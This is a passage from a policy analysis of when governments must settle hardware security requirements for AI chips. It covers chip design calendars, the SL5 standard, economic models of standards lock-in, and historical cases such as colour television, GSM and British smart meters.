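- The fast one combines OpenAI's nine-month design with Rubin's ten months to volume, which no company is known to have achieved on the same chip.

| What the requirement changes | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
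| New security block or new connections between blocks (start of architecture) | January 2026 | April 2027 | June 2028 |
| Details of a planned block, such as more fuses or protected counters (RTL freeze) | May 2027 | April 2028 | December 2028 |
| Start-up code in read-only memory, or a small repair (tape-out) | January 2028 | October 2028 | March 2029 |
| Circuit board or protective casing | July 2028 | January 2029 | July 2029 |
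| Updatable firmware that must be present at sale | July 2029 | September 2029 | October 2029 |

The freeze dates assume that physical design and final checks take the last third of the design period. The dates for boards and firmware are rougher, and assume that a board takes 6 to 18 months and firmware takes 3 to 6 months. A regulator should replace all of these assumptions with the companies' own figures, obtained in confidence if necessary.

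Intel's 18A manufacturing process provides a partial check on the middle calendar, which runs for 33 months. Chip design on a new process typically begins with version 0.5 of the factory's design kit, a package of rules and models for designers. Wong and colleagues date that version for 18A to March 2023, and Intel launched its first 18A processors 34 months later, in January 2026. But the close match is partly luck, because those are laptop chips on a new process.

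In December 2026, a requirement for a new block in the January 2030 chip is almost a year late on the slow calendar, but it has four months left on the middle calendar and 18 on the fast one. It is probably too late to require a new block in Feynman. If Feynman ships in volume in June 2028, the last date to do so was November 2026 even on the fast calendar, although smaller changes may still be possible.

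These dates also assume that the feature is ready to design, but hardened physical security still has to be developed. CNAS estimates that this would take 18 months to four years, so work would have to start between January 2026 and July 2028 to finish by January 2030. If chip designers can't plan the chip until the research is finished, it would have to start even earlier.

### How the SL5 Standard chose its first requirements

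Security Level 5 (SL5) is protection meant to stop the most capable states from stealing or sabotaging advanced AI models. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) used lead times to decide what to specify first in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft published in March for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies. They want those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

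The first draft therefore focuses on things that organisations must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings, hardware purchases and staff vetting. SL5 also requires many other controls, but the task force left most of them for later versions because companies can add them faster.

The draft tells buyers of AI chips to require security features in their purchase contracts. These include a root of trust, attestation, encrypted links between chips, tamper protection, and memory that the chip can block the host computer from accessing. Buyers should raise these features with vendors during the architecture phase, because they take years to develop and "influence over roadmaps cannot be gained retroactively". Buyers would then test a sample of the delivered chips to confirm that the features work.

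On the middle calendar, a vendor that accepted the March 2026 draft immediately could ship a chip with new blocks in volume in December 2028. If the requirements took another year to settle, the chip would ship in December 2029, at the end of the task force's window. For one of the gaps, the draft mentions a software alternative, which is to run only code bundles that someone has checked for ways to leak data. This avoids waiting for a vendor but may be harder to operate.

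The task force's members are potential buyers who want their own chips protected, so vendors have a commercial reason to listen to them. Location checks and usage limits serve governments, often against the buyer's wishes. Advocates of these measures can copy the SL5 approach to timing, but they can't count on customers to ask for them.

### What AI design tools can shorten

Jalapeño is the best evidence so far that AI is shortening chip design. It took nine months, half the low end of the usual range, and OpenAI says that its models helped engineers explore designs, speed up verification and improve the arithmetic circuits. But AI wasn't the only reason for the speed. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI's partner Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one custom chip to the next, and that the chip didn't have to stay compatible with older OpenAI products.

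Design companies and their suppliers report large gains from AI on particular tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* describes how NVIDIA adapts a library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process. That used to take eight engineers ten months, and one GPU now does it overnight. But if those engineers worked in parallel with the rest of the project, the saving in labour may not bring tape-out forward by ten months, or at all. NVIDIA's chief scientist, William Dally, thinks AI is still a long way from designing a processor alone. Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (2026) relays a claim by Synopsys, a maker of design software, that its verification agent can produce tested RTL up to 50 times faster. That figure is a maximum from a comparison Synopsys chose, so typical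 gains may be much smaller.

Even if companies designed chips much faster, most of the other steps would take just as long. Halving the 18 months of design in the middle calendar cuts the total from 33 months to 24 and moves the deadline for a new block from April 2027 to January 2028. Wafers still spend three to four months in the factory, and chips must spend time under heat and electrical stress in reliability tests. Companies also have to reserve factory, memory and packaging capacity well ahead. Jalapeño took nine months to design, but about 13 months will pass between tape-out and its first deployment, planned for the end of 2026.

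AI helps with some of the work after tape-out, particularly software. OpenAI's engineers used it to get three models that weren't in Jalapeño's original production plan running fast on the chip in two months. AI may also make late changes cheaper by speeding up repeat verification. A regulator could reasonably plan on the middle calendar today and move to a faster one for any company that has shown it can meet the faster dates on a chip sold in volume.

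### Common errors in the count

Most mistakes make the deadline look later than it is:

- Counting from a law's enactment. Designers need a stable specification that states the function, the attacker it must resist and the test it must pass. If a law passes in January 2027 and an agency takes 18 months to write the specification, designers get it in July 2028, a month too late for a new block even on the fast calendar.
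- Treating tape-out as the deadline for every hardware change. New functions have to be in the code before the RTL freeze, which comes three to eight months earlier on the calendars above.
- Relying on the second version of the chip. Companies expect to need one, but mainly for faults and improvements they have already planned, and a new feature may bring faults that need a third.
- Counting back from a launch event. OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño in June 2026, about 18 months before most of its planned output. Counting from the launch makes a feature seem likely to be widespread much sooner than it will be.
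- Taking the fastest company as typical. A deadline set by OpenAI's nine months would exclude a competitor that needs two years, and the slower company might be the one whose chips the government most wants to cover.

Some requirements can be settled after the architecture deadline. For the January 2030 chip, a regulator who needs only a different message format in updatable firmware can wait until 2029 to settle it, rather than doing so in 2027.

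## Judging whether the industry is about to settle on a design

A design calendar gives the last date for adding a feature to one chip, but not how long the industry will remain undecided. As long as AMD, Google and NVIDIA each use a different attestation format, a regulator can still pick one or ask for a common one. If server software, auditors and rival designs all come to depend on NVIDIA's format, asking for a different one becomes expensive, even if every company still has unfinished chips it could change.

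Since the 1980s, economists have studied how industries settle on a design. Their models show what makes this happen quickly and what a regulator could watch for, though they can't predict when the AI chip industry will settle.

### Arthur's adoption model

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled a market in which two new technologies compete to replace an old one. The version that economists usually cite came out in 1989. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half are of type R and naturally prefer technology A, and the other half are of type S and prefer B. But each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because suppliers learn to improve it or because users benefit from compatibility (a network effect). If *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of earlier buyers who chose A and B, the payoffs are:

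| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | *a*_R + *r* × *n*_A | *b*_R + *r* × *n*_B |
| S | *a*_S + *s* × *n*_A | *b*_S + *s* × *n*_B |

The *a* and *b* terms are what each technology is worth with no other users, and *r* and *s* are what each earlier adoption adds. A buyer takes whichever payoff is higher. An S buyer therefore gives up B for A when

*n*_A − *n*_B > (*b*_S − *a*_S) / *s*

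and an R buyer gives up A for B when

*n*_B − *n*_A > (*a*_R − *b*_R) / *r*

Once the lead passes either threshold, both types choose the leader, so the lead keeps growing and the market has locked in.

Suppose a buyer's preferred technology is worth 10, the other is worth 8, and each earlier adoption adds 0.8. The threshold is 2 / 0.8 = 2.5, so a lead of three ends the race. One possible run goes like this:

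| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | Total, A–B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (R) | 10.0 | 8.0 | A | 1–0 |
| 2 (S) | 8.8 | 10.0 | B | 1–1 |
| 3 (R) | 10.8 | 8.8 | A | 2–1 |
| 4 (R) | 11.6 | 8.8 | A | 3–1 |
| 5 (S) | 10.4 | 10.8 | B | 3–2 |
| 6 (R) | 12.4 | 9.6 | A | 4–2 |
| 7 (R) | 13.2 | 9.6 | A | 5–2 |
| 8 (S) | 12.0 | 11.6 | A | 6–2 |

The eighth buyer prefers B but takes A, and every later buyer will take A too. If the three S buyers had come first, B would have led 3–0, and the first R buyer would have valued B at 10.4 and A at 10. B would then have won with the same eight buyers in a different order.

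The model also gives an expected length for the race. Until one side reaches the decisive lead, each buyer moves the gap up or down by one with equal probability. If a lead of *N* ends the race and the present lead is *d*, the race lasts another *N*² − *d*² buyers on average. In the example, that is nine buyers from a level start and five once one side leads by two. Puffert's *Path dependence* gives a version in which ten adoptions add 1 to the payoff. The lead must then exceed 20, and the average race takes 441 buyers. Halving the network effect roughly quadruples the average length of the race.

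For AI chips, the "buyers" that matter most are a handful of chip designers and large cloud companies. Even a race that is long in the model's terms could therefore end after a few board decisions at these companies.

In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix to a paper on simulation models, a technology locks in when a buyer who prefers its rival first adopts it anyway. For AI chips, the equivalent visible sign would be a designer that has its own working attestation format but ships a competitor's. After that point, small subsidies for the losing technology achieve nothing, because the gap in payoffs keeps widening. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to work may drive out the leading technology.

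Arthur used a different set of payoffs to show how the worse technology can win. Technology A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. B would catch up after 30 adoptions and be worth 31 against A's 19 after 90, but nobody wants to be the first to accept 4 when 10 is available. A quick software check might resemble A and a hardened circuit B, if the circuit became cheap only after several generations of use.

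### Excess inertia and excess momentum

The buyers in Arthur's model look only at past choices. In papers published in 1985 and 1986, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied users who also think about what others will do next.

Suppose two cloud companies use an old attestation format. Each would gain 3 if both moved to a better one, but would lose 5 by moving alone. A company will go first only if it thinks the other is more than 62.5% likely to follow. If neither knows how much the other wants the change, both may keep the old format even though both would benefit from moving. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. In their basic model it disappears when each company knows the other's payoffs, because the first to move can be sure that the other will follow. A regulator may therefore be able to help chip companies move to a better standard by getting them to state their intentions,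 without mandating the standard.

The opposite mistake is excess momentum, in which new users adopt a new standard even though people still on the old one lose more than the new users gain. This may happen because new users consider only their own benefit, while the people on the old standard lose software, support and trading partners. Announcing a new product can be enough to start the shift if it persuades buyers to wait for it.

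Expectations about which format will win can also decide the outcome before the network effect begins. Puffert describes how suppliers and distributors of video recorders moved to VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to beat Betamax. Film rental, which later made the larger network so valuable, became important only when VHS already had a strong lead. Counting the chips in use could miss such a shift, so a regulator should also ask designers and cloud companies which format they expect to use in three years.

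### David's three timing problems

In an essay of 1987, the economic historian Paul David described three difficulties for a government that wants to influence such a race.

- **The narrow policy window.** A modest push can decide the outcome while the competitors are nearly level. This period may be short, and people often recognise it only afterwards.
- **The blind giant.** The government has the most power at the beginning, when it knows least about which technology will turn out better.
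- **The angry orphans.** Whichever standard wins, some users will have bought the other one. They lose support and compatible products, and they may blame the government if it helped to choose.

David (2000) argued in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that governments should slow the market down, keeping options open for longer than impatient companies would like, and use the time to improve the information available to everyone. How long they should wait depends on how fast that information improves, and they will learn very little by waiting if nobody is running tests.

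*Standards battles and public policy*, by Cabral and Kretschmer, puts similar advice into Arthur's model. The government in their version knows that one standard is better but not which one. If it cares only about today's users, it should back the leader immediately, because that benefits the most people. If it cares only about future users, it should wait until the race is almost over and then help the standard that is behind, by enough to halve the gap. With a lead of 20, for example, it would arrange the next ten adoptions for the standard that is behind. This gives the market more time to correct a mistake. The government doesn't erase the whole lead because the leader is more likely to be the better standard. A government that cares about both groups of users may do best by backing neither standard.

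This is hard to apply to AI chips because it assumes that the government knows how close the race is to its end, which nobody can measure directly. It also assumes that the government can learn about quality from what people buy. But buyers choose AI chips for speed, price and software, so a chip's popularity is almost no evidence of whether its location check would withstand a determined smuggler. A regulator that waits therefore has to pay for attacks on prototypes to find out.

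### Clark's gap between research and investment

David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, offered a simpler rule. Committees should set standards after research on a new technology has peaked but before the surge of commercial investment that tends to come later. Any earlier, they don't understand the technology well enough, and once the investment has begun, companies have spent too much on their own designs to follow someone else's.

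Clark's rule is a rule of thumb with no data behind it. If it applied to AI chips as a whole, there would be no good time to set a standard, because investment in the chips is already enormous and nobody has built a working prototype of a guarantee processor. It makes more sense to apply the rule to each function separately. Signed start-up and basic attestation rest on decades-old research, and companies are now investing in software that depends on them, so the gap between research and investment is closing or has closed for those functions. Research on compute metering hasn't peaked, and very few companies have invested in it.

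### How common is bad lock-in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with a bad standard. They argued in 1995 that if a better one exists, somebody can make money by moving people to it. For example, the owner of technology B in Arthur's second example could sell below cost to the first users and recover the loss later. If nobody finds this worthwhile, the cost of changing probably exceeds the benefit, and keeping the old standard is efficient. People may still regret decisions they made without knowing the future, but Liebowitz and Margolis call the result a market failure only if people could have foreseen it and profitably avoided it. They said nobody had demonstrated such a case.

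Liebowitz and Margolis seriously weakened the most famous example, David's 1985 argument that typists were stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although the Dvorak layout was much faster. They showed that the claim about Dvorak's speed rested on dubious experiments, and they cited studies that put its advantage at 2–6% at most. Donald Norman, an expert on ergonomics, puts it at about 10%. Puffert, who is sympathetic to David, accepts that retraining typists would cost more than it gained.

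David objected to this test because a standard can be too expensive to replace and still have been a costly mistake, since people might have avoided the expense by choosing differently at the start. He uses "lock-in" to mean only that a system will stay as it is until something from outside disturbs it, whether or not the result is inefficient. This definition is more useful to a regulator who has yet to choose a standard, while Liebowitz and Margolis's test matters more when deciding whether to replace one.

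British coal wagons are a stronger example than keyboards. Collieries and other firms owned thousands of small, badly maintained wagons. The railways had to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and they would have had to compensate the owners. The small wagons stayed until the government nationalised the coal industry and the railways after the Second World War. Even this example is open to dispute, because Scott didn't estimate the cost of changing the law earlier.

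AI chips resemble the wagons in the most important respect here. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument depends on an entrepreneur who can profit from the better standard. A more secure location check benefits export officials, but the chip's buyer pays for it and may prefer to do without. An entrepreneur who designs one has nobody to sell it to unless a government pays for it or requires it as a condition of sale. Bad governance standards may therefore last longer than bad keyboard standards would.

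Puffert's history of railway gauges, by contrast, suggests that a mediocre standard everyone shares can be better than a delay that leaves each region with a good one of its own. Many engineers think the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches is too narrow, but the loss from using it has been small compared with the loss from having several gauges. North America had six in wide use by the 1870s. Spain still has its own because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion.

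### Colour television, 1950 to 1953

In October 1950 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, approved a colour television system from the broadcaster CBS. The system produced colour with a spinning disc of filters, and its pictures were better than those CBS's rival RCA could show at the time. But Americans already owned millions of black-and-white sets, which needed an adapter to show CBS colour broadcasts even in black and white.

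RCA sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's decision in May 1951. CBS began regular colour broadcasts a month later. In October the government asked it to stop making colour sets, to save materials for the Korean War. Meanwhile people kept buying black-and-white sets, and RCA and an industry committee, the NTSC, improved a colour system whose signals those sets could receive. The FCC approved the NTSC system in December 1953, reversing its earlier choice.

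All three of David's problems appear in these three years. The FCC had full legal power in 1950, but it judged RCA's system by prototypes that improved greatly soon afterwards. Every month of litigation added to the installed base of sets, which hurt CBS's chances. There were few angry orphans only because CBS had sold so few colour sets. It is impossible to know whether CBS could have won without the war and the lawsuit, so the case is weak evidence that the market would have rejected its system anyway.

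The second decision lasted much longer. Full-power American stations broadcast in NTSC until 2009, although European engineers had developed a system with more stable colours by the 1960s. Arthur lists American colour television among choices that were made for sound engineering reasons but became hard to reverse. Cabral and Kretschmer cite it as a case where a government should think mainly of future users, because nothing was likely to replace television soon.

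For AI chips, the case suggests looking at the installed base before comparing designs. A new attestation format that existing verifiers can read has the same advantage as NTSC's color system, which worked with existing televisions. A format that requires every operator to replace its software has the same problem as CBS's system, and its chances get worse as the old software spreads.

### Second-generation mobile phones

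Europe and the United States had different policies on standards for the first digital mobile phones, which created something close to an experiment. European operators agreed in 1987 to use a single standard, GSM, and the European Commission supported it from very early on. The FCC let American operators choose their own standards, and they built several incompatible networks. Gandal, Salant and Waverman compared the two policies in a 2003 paper, which Cabral and Kretschmer cite as a qualitative assessment.

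According to Cabral and Kretschmer, mobile phones at first spread faster in Europe than in America, at comparable prices, and were much easier to use outside their home network. As the technology matured, adoption became similar in both places and American roaming worked almost as well as European roaming.

The American approach proved useful later because one of the competing technologies was CDMA, which lets many phones share the same frequencies by giving each a different code. Qualcomm first demonstrated CDMA publicly for mobile phones in 1989, two years after the European agreement. Both rival third-generation standards were based on it. By choosing early, Europe missed a better radio technology, but only for one generation of equipment.

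Europe also benefited from the American experiment. If the United States had required GSM too, CDMA's developers would have had far fewer chances to show that it worked, and European engineers would have known less when they designed the next generation. This risk is serious for AI chips because a few companies supply nearly the whole world. One American mandate could put the same design everywhere and leave no other large market for trying an alternative.

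The comparison has limits. Europe and America differed in geography, pricing and the quality of their fixed-line networks, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the choice of standard. Phone users also gained directly from compatibility, because they wanted to travel with their phones.

### Who gains from a common design

The buyer of an AI chip gains almost nothing when another buyer's chip can prove its location. This means *r* and *s* in Arthur's formula are close to zero, so the threshold for lock-in is very high, and buyers' choices alone would leave the industry without a settled design indefinitely. The network effects come from the people and software around the chip.

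Verifiers gain the most from a common format, because an export office that receives signed reports in five formats needs software, reference values and trained staff for each. Cloud operators with chips from several companies would also like a single tool to manage them. Software developers support the formats that most of their customers use, which makes those formats more attractive to new customers.

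Certification has a similar effect, but the effect is weaker for companies that sell more chips. Suppose an independent laboratory charges $5 million to test an attestation design. That is $5,000 per chip for a company that sells 1,000 chips, $50 for one that sells 100,000, and $5 for one that sells a million. A start-up therefore has a strong reason to copy a design that has already passed, while NVIDIA can easily afford to have its own tested. Arthur noted that two technologies may share a market if the benefits of further adoption level off. Among the large chip companies, this seems more likely than convergence on a single design.

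Farrell (2011) lists four ways for products to become compatible: users can converge without coordination, companies can negotiate in a standards body, everyone can follow a leader, or people can use converters and support more than one system. All four are available for AI chips. A verification service could act as a converter by reading each company's reports and giving the regulator a single answer. This would preserve competition between designs, but it can't add a function that a chip lacks. For example, if a chip doesn't sign its timed replies, no converter can make its location report trustworthy.

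### Caliptra and the proprietary designs

Caliptra is the main attempt to negotiate a common root of trust. It began in the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware. Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a designer can place inside a larger chip, such as a processor or GPU. Its developers publish the code, so outsiders can look for flaws before a company builds it into a chip. They released version 1.0 in 2024, and the second version adds signatures designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

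Caliptra supplies the trustworthy identity and firmware measurements needed to estimate a chip's location, count its calculations or enforce a licence, but it doesn't perform those functions itself. Ansari notes that FlexHEG's designers recommend Caliptra, or the similar OpenTitan, for their guarantee processor because the public could then inspect the logic that checks compliance. A regulator could therefore find that the industry has settled on how a chip identifies itself long before it agrees on how to count the chip's calculations.

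OCP also publishes security requirements for data-centre devices and runs a programme in which independent reviewers examine firmware. It can't force a chip company to take part, but its members include some of the largest buyers of data-centre equipment, who can put OCP's requirements into their purchase contracts. However, these requirements protect the cloud company, not a verifier who distrusts it.

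Chip companies still rely on proprietary designs. NVIDIA helped start Caliptra, but that doesn't commit it to using the block in every GPU. The H100 has its own root of trust, and a protected area of the server's main processor checks the GPU's attestation reports. Intel, AMD and Arm have each developed a different way to isolate sensitive work on main processors. Intel has two, SGX for single programs and the later TDX for whole virtual machines. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. If every company had adopted SGX as the common standard, they would all have shared its weaknesses.

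The history of these processors suggests that several security designs can coexist for years. A regulator should become concerned if that changes, for example if a major cloud company drops support for all but one format or auditors start refusing the others. NVIDIA's new condition for overseas neoclouds isn't a sign that the industry is settling on one design, because customers who already own NVIDIA's chips had no competing tool to choose. But it makes NVIDIA's own format harder to change.

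### China's separate supply

An American or allied standard doesn't bind companies that design and make their chips in China, such as Huawei. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data in which the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. These shares show where the clusters were, not who made the chips, so they overstate how much of the world's computing an American hardware rule would not have covered.

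Assessments of China's progress differ widely. Ansari cites one researcher who thinks Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key areas, another who finds recent Chinese chips close to recent Western designs, and a third who thinks self-sufficiency is years or decades away. The researchers may disagree partly because they are measuring different things, since a country can design a competitive chip without being able to make it cheaply in large numbers.

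Export rules can also speed up the competition they are meant to prevent. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls encourage the rival to develop its own industry, while very loose ones allow constant evasion. Governance features could also help a rival's industry grow by putting off buyers in other countries. A buyer who dislikes American location checks may accept a slower Chinese chip, and each such sale helps pay for software that makes the next sale easier. These network effects work against the regulator and apply to the whole chip, not just its security block.

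### Is the regulator's window closing?

Even if the industry stays undecided on a design, governments could lose their power over it as chip manufacturing spreads. In 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced logic chips, and fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer. This concentration gives regulators leverage, which Ansari expects to erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in an optimistic one.

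The most demanding features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between July 2032 and January 2035. The fastest path would finish just after the pessimistic date, and the slowest would finish about a year before the optimistic one.

This is a good reason to hurry the research, but the dates are much less certain than they look. Both ends of the window are scenarios, and they combine three trends with different effects. Only the spread of manufacturing reduces a government's power to tell chip designers what to include. The other two trends make limits on computing less effective, but they don't stop a chip from reporting its location. More efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model needs, which makes a compute limit less useful even if every chip obeys it.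 Better methods of distributed training weaken limits on how many chips an operator can connect. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

Features also don't have to be widespread before the window closes. A government needs leverage only while companies design and sell the chips, because the circuits stay in the chips afterwards. If designers start only when the research is complete and then need 33 months to reach volume production, as on the middle calendar, the first chips would ship between April 2031 and October 2033. That leaves several months before 2032 on the fastest path and more than two years before 2036 on the slowest. But companies could drop the feature from later generations if the government had lost its leverage by then.

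The leverage won't disappear everywhere at once, either. The most likely place for it to disappear first is China, the main target of the export rules. American law could still require location checks on NVIDIA's exports in 2036, but the checks would matter less if smugglers' customers could buy a good Chinese chip instead. A treaty would depend less on concentration, because China could agree to put compatible features into its own chips. China would have to trust the design, however, and would probably accept an open one such as Caliptra more readily than NVIDIA's.

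Ansari advises funding the missing research now, starting international work on hardware security specifications, and not legislating as if unfinished mechanisms already existed. The argument from concentration supports that advice, but not choosing a metering architecture in 2027, because a mandate for a design that fails would use up the same years.

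## Estimating the cost of a late standard

While a regulator waits for a better design, companies go on installing chips that lack the feature. To estimate the cost of the delay, the regulator needs to know how fast the number of installed chips is growing, how long chips stay in use, and how much it would cost to deal with those installed without the feature.

### The compliant share

Suppose the installed base doubles every *d* months, no chip leaves service, and every chip installed after the standard takes effect complies. If there are *N* chips on that date, there will be *N* × 2^(*t*/*d*) chips *t* months later, and the original *N* will still lack the feature. The compliant share is therefore

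share = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*)

When *d* is 12, the share is 50% after one year, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. When *d* is 36, the share reaches 50% after three years.

Retirement speeds this up. If a fraction *k* of the old chips is still in service after *t* months, the share becomes

share = 1 − *k* × 2^(−*t*/*d*)

Here *d* is the doubling time of the chips in service, so companies must replace retired chips as well as add new ones. The table shows both versions, and the retirement rows assume that owners retire a fifth of the remaining old chips each year.

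| Doubling time | Retirement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | None | 21% | 37% | 50% |
| 36 months | A fifth a year | 37% | 60% | 74% |
| 12 months | None | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 12 months | A fifth a year | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 7 months | None | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 7 months | A fifth a year | 76% | 94% | 99% |

After three years, retiring old chips adds 24 percentage points to new chips' share of the total if the doubling time is 36 months, but only about one point if it is seven months, because new chips already far outnumber old ones in that case.

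### Current figures for AI chips

AI chips are now closest to the seven-month rows. In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson reports that the research group Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales and found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% range of six to eight months for the doubling time, so the compliant share after one year would be between 65% and 75%.

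These figures are in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two. Newer chips are more powerful, so the share of chips that comply rises more slowly than the share of computing power that does. If the average chip in use became 40% more powerful each year, a 3.3-fold rise in capacity would need only about 2.4 times as many chips, and 58% of chips would comply after a year instead of 70%. An export office that has to check every chip should use the lower figure.

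The formula also assumes that every new chip complies. Buyers do move to new generations quickly. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), NVIDIA's B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue by January 2026, and the H100 less than 10%. But if manufacturers could keep selling an older design and it made up a tenth of new capacity, the compliant share after one year would be 63%.

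Most AI chips are so new that there is little evidence on how long they last, but accountants still have to estimate it. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the period over which it writes off most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years. A company may also keep using a chip after writing it off, or sell it. For export controls, a chip that has gone to an unknown buyer is more worrying than one in an American data centre, so *k* should include every working chip, whoever owns it.

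### Share and quantity

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A standard that took effect in January 2025 would therefore have missed about 5 million H100-equivalents, and one that took effect a year later would have missed about 15 million. If growth stayed steady, either standard would cover about 97% of computing power three years after taking effect, but the later one would exclude another 10 million H100-equivalents for as long as they work.

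If the stock of chips doubles every *d* months, a delay of *m* months multiplies the number that the standard misses by 2^(*m*/*d*). A year's delay adds 26% when the stock doubles every 36 months, 100% when it doubles every 12, and about 230% when it doubles every seven. Fast growth soon makes the old chips a small minority, but it doesn't remove any of them, and it increases the number that a late standard misses.

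Whether the share or the quantity of noncompliant chips matters more depends on the danger. If a smuggler needs 100,000 H100-equivalents to train a model that a government wants to prevent, 15 million noncompliant H100-equivalents are enough for 150 such projects, however many compliant chips there are. If the government is worried only about the most advanced models, which need more computing power each year, old chips matter less over time and the share is a better guide. Export officials should look mainly at the quantity, since a smuggler needs only a small part of the total.

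### If construction slows

The 97% figure depends on companies adding more computing power each year than the year before. Suppose instead that a standard takes effect after a year of 3.3-fold growth, and companies keep adding the same amount each year as they did in that year. The compliant share would be 41% after one year, 58% after two and 68% after three. If construction stopped completely, the share would rise only as old chips left service. A slump after the standard takes effect doesn't change how much computing power the standard missed, but the old chips remain a large part of the total for longer. Owners who can't get new chips will probably also keep their old ones running.

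Growth will have to slow eventually. The Decoder reports that the 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. If a government settled the requirements for a new security block in January 2027, the first chips would go on sale in October 2029 under the middle design calendar. At 3.3-fold annual growth, the stock would by then be about 1.3 billion H100-equivalents and need about 880 gigawatts at the same efficiency. More efficient chips would reduce that figure, but probably not enough to make it plausible. A regulator therefore shouldn't rely on the seven-month rows for a standard that needs new silicon.

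### Britain's smart meters

Britain installed millions of smart meters before a better standard for them was finished. A smart meter automatically sends its readings to the energy supplier. British suppliers install the meters and customers can switch supplier, so a customer's new supplier needs to be able to read a meter that a different supplier installed.

According to *Rolling out smart meters* (2018), a report by the UK's National Audit Office, the government planned from the start to build a central data network for all suppliers, with a second-generation meter, SMETS2, designed to work with it. But in 2011 it expected the network to take until 2014, and some suppliers were already fitting their own meters. It let suppliers start with a simpler first-generation standard, SMETS1, so that customers would get accurate bills sooner and suppliers could learn from experience. Each supplier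 set up its own communications system for these meters, and the government planned to connect them all to the central network later. It made no economic assessment of starting sooner.

SMETS2 was three years late because it was more complex than expected and the network company took longer than planned to fix defects. The first SMETS2 meter went into a home in July 2017. Suppliers had a legal deadline of 2020 and could count SMETS1 meters towards it. In 2015 the government proposed a date after which new SMETS1 meters would no longer count, then postponed it four times. Stopping the installations would have disrupted the supply chain, and the government's contingency plan for a delay was to carry on with SMETS1. The 2013 business case had allowed for 5.4 million SMETS1 meters, but by June 2018 there were 12.5 million.

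About 70% of SMETS1 meters would lose their smart functions if the customer switched supplier, because the new supplier couldn't communicate with them. By June 2018, 943,000 smart meters were working as ordinary ones. The competition regulator thought the problem would discourage people from switching. The government pointed to a survey in which 22% of households with SMETS1 meters had switched in the past year, against 17% of those with traditional meters. But people who often switch may also have been keener to get a smart meter, so the survey doesn't settle whether the problem discouraged switching.

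To repair the old meters, the network company had to connect them to the central network, which meant translating messages between the two standards and adding security. The government wanted this done by the end of 2022. The National Audit Office's *Update on the rollout of smart meters* (2023) found that 11 million meters had moved to the network by May 2023 and about 4 million had not, including more than 500,000 that might never be able to join it. Nearly half of all smart meters were still first-generation, almost six years after the first SMETS2 meter was installed.

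The cost of the repair is hard to separate from that of the central network. The network's forecast costs to 2025 rose by £0.9 billion between 2013 and 2018, but mainly because SMETS2 and the network were complex. The cost of replacing meters beyond repair is clearer. The National Audit Office estimated in 2018 that replacing a tenth of the 12.5 million meters would cost about £140 million in 2011 prices, or £112 each. At that rate, replacing 500,000 would cost £56 million and replacing all 12.5 million £1.4 billion. Connecting the old meters therefore probably saved money, even though it took longer than planned.

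Waiting for SMETS2 might not have been cheaper. The government estimated that each extra year on the rollout would reduce its net benefit by about £150 million. If a late start cost the same as a late finish, three years of waiting would have cost about £450 million, roughly as much as replacing a third of the SMETS1 meters. This comparison is rough, but the government could have made a similar one in 2011. *Letter to PAC Committee from Miatta Fahnbulleh MP* (2025) put the expected net benefit of all smart meters installed by the end of 2024 at £2.2 billion. That figure covers both generations of meter, so it doesn't show whether the early start was worthwhile.

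### When the mobile networks close

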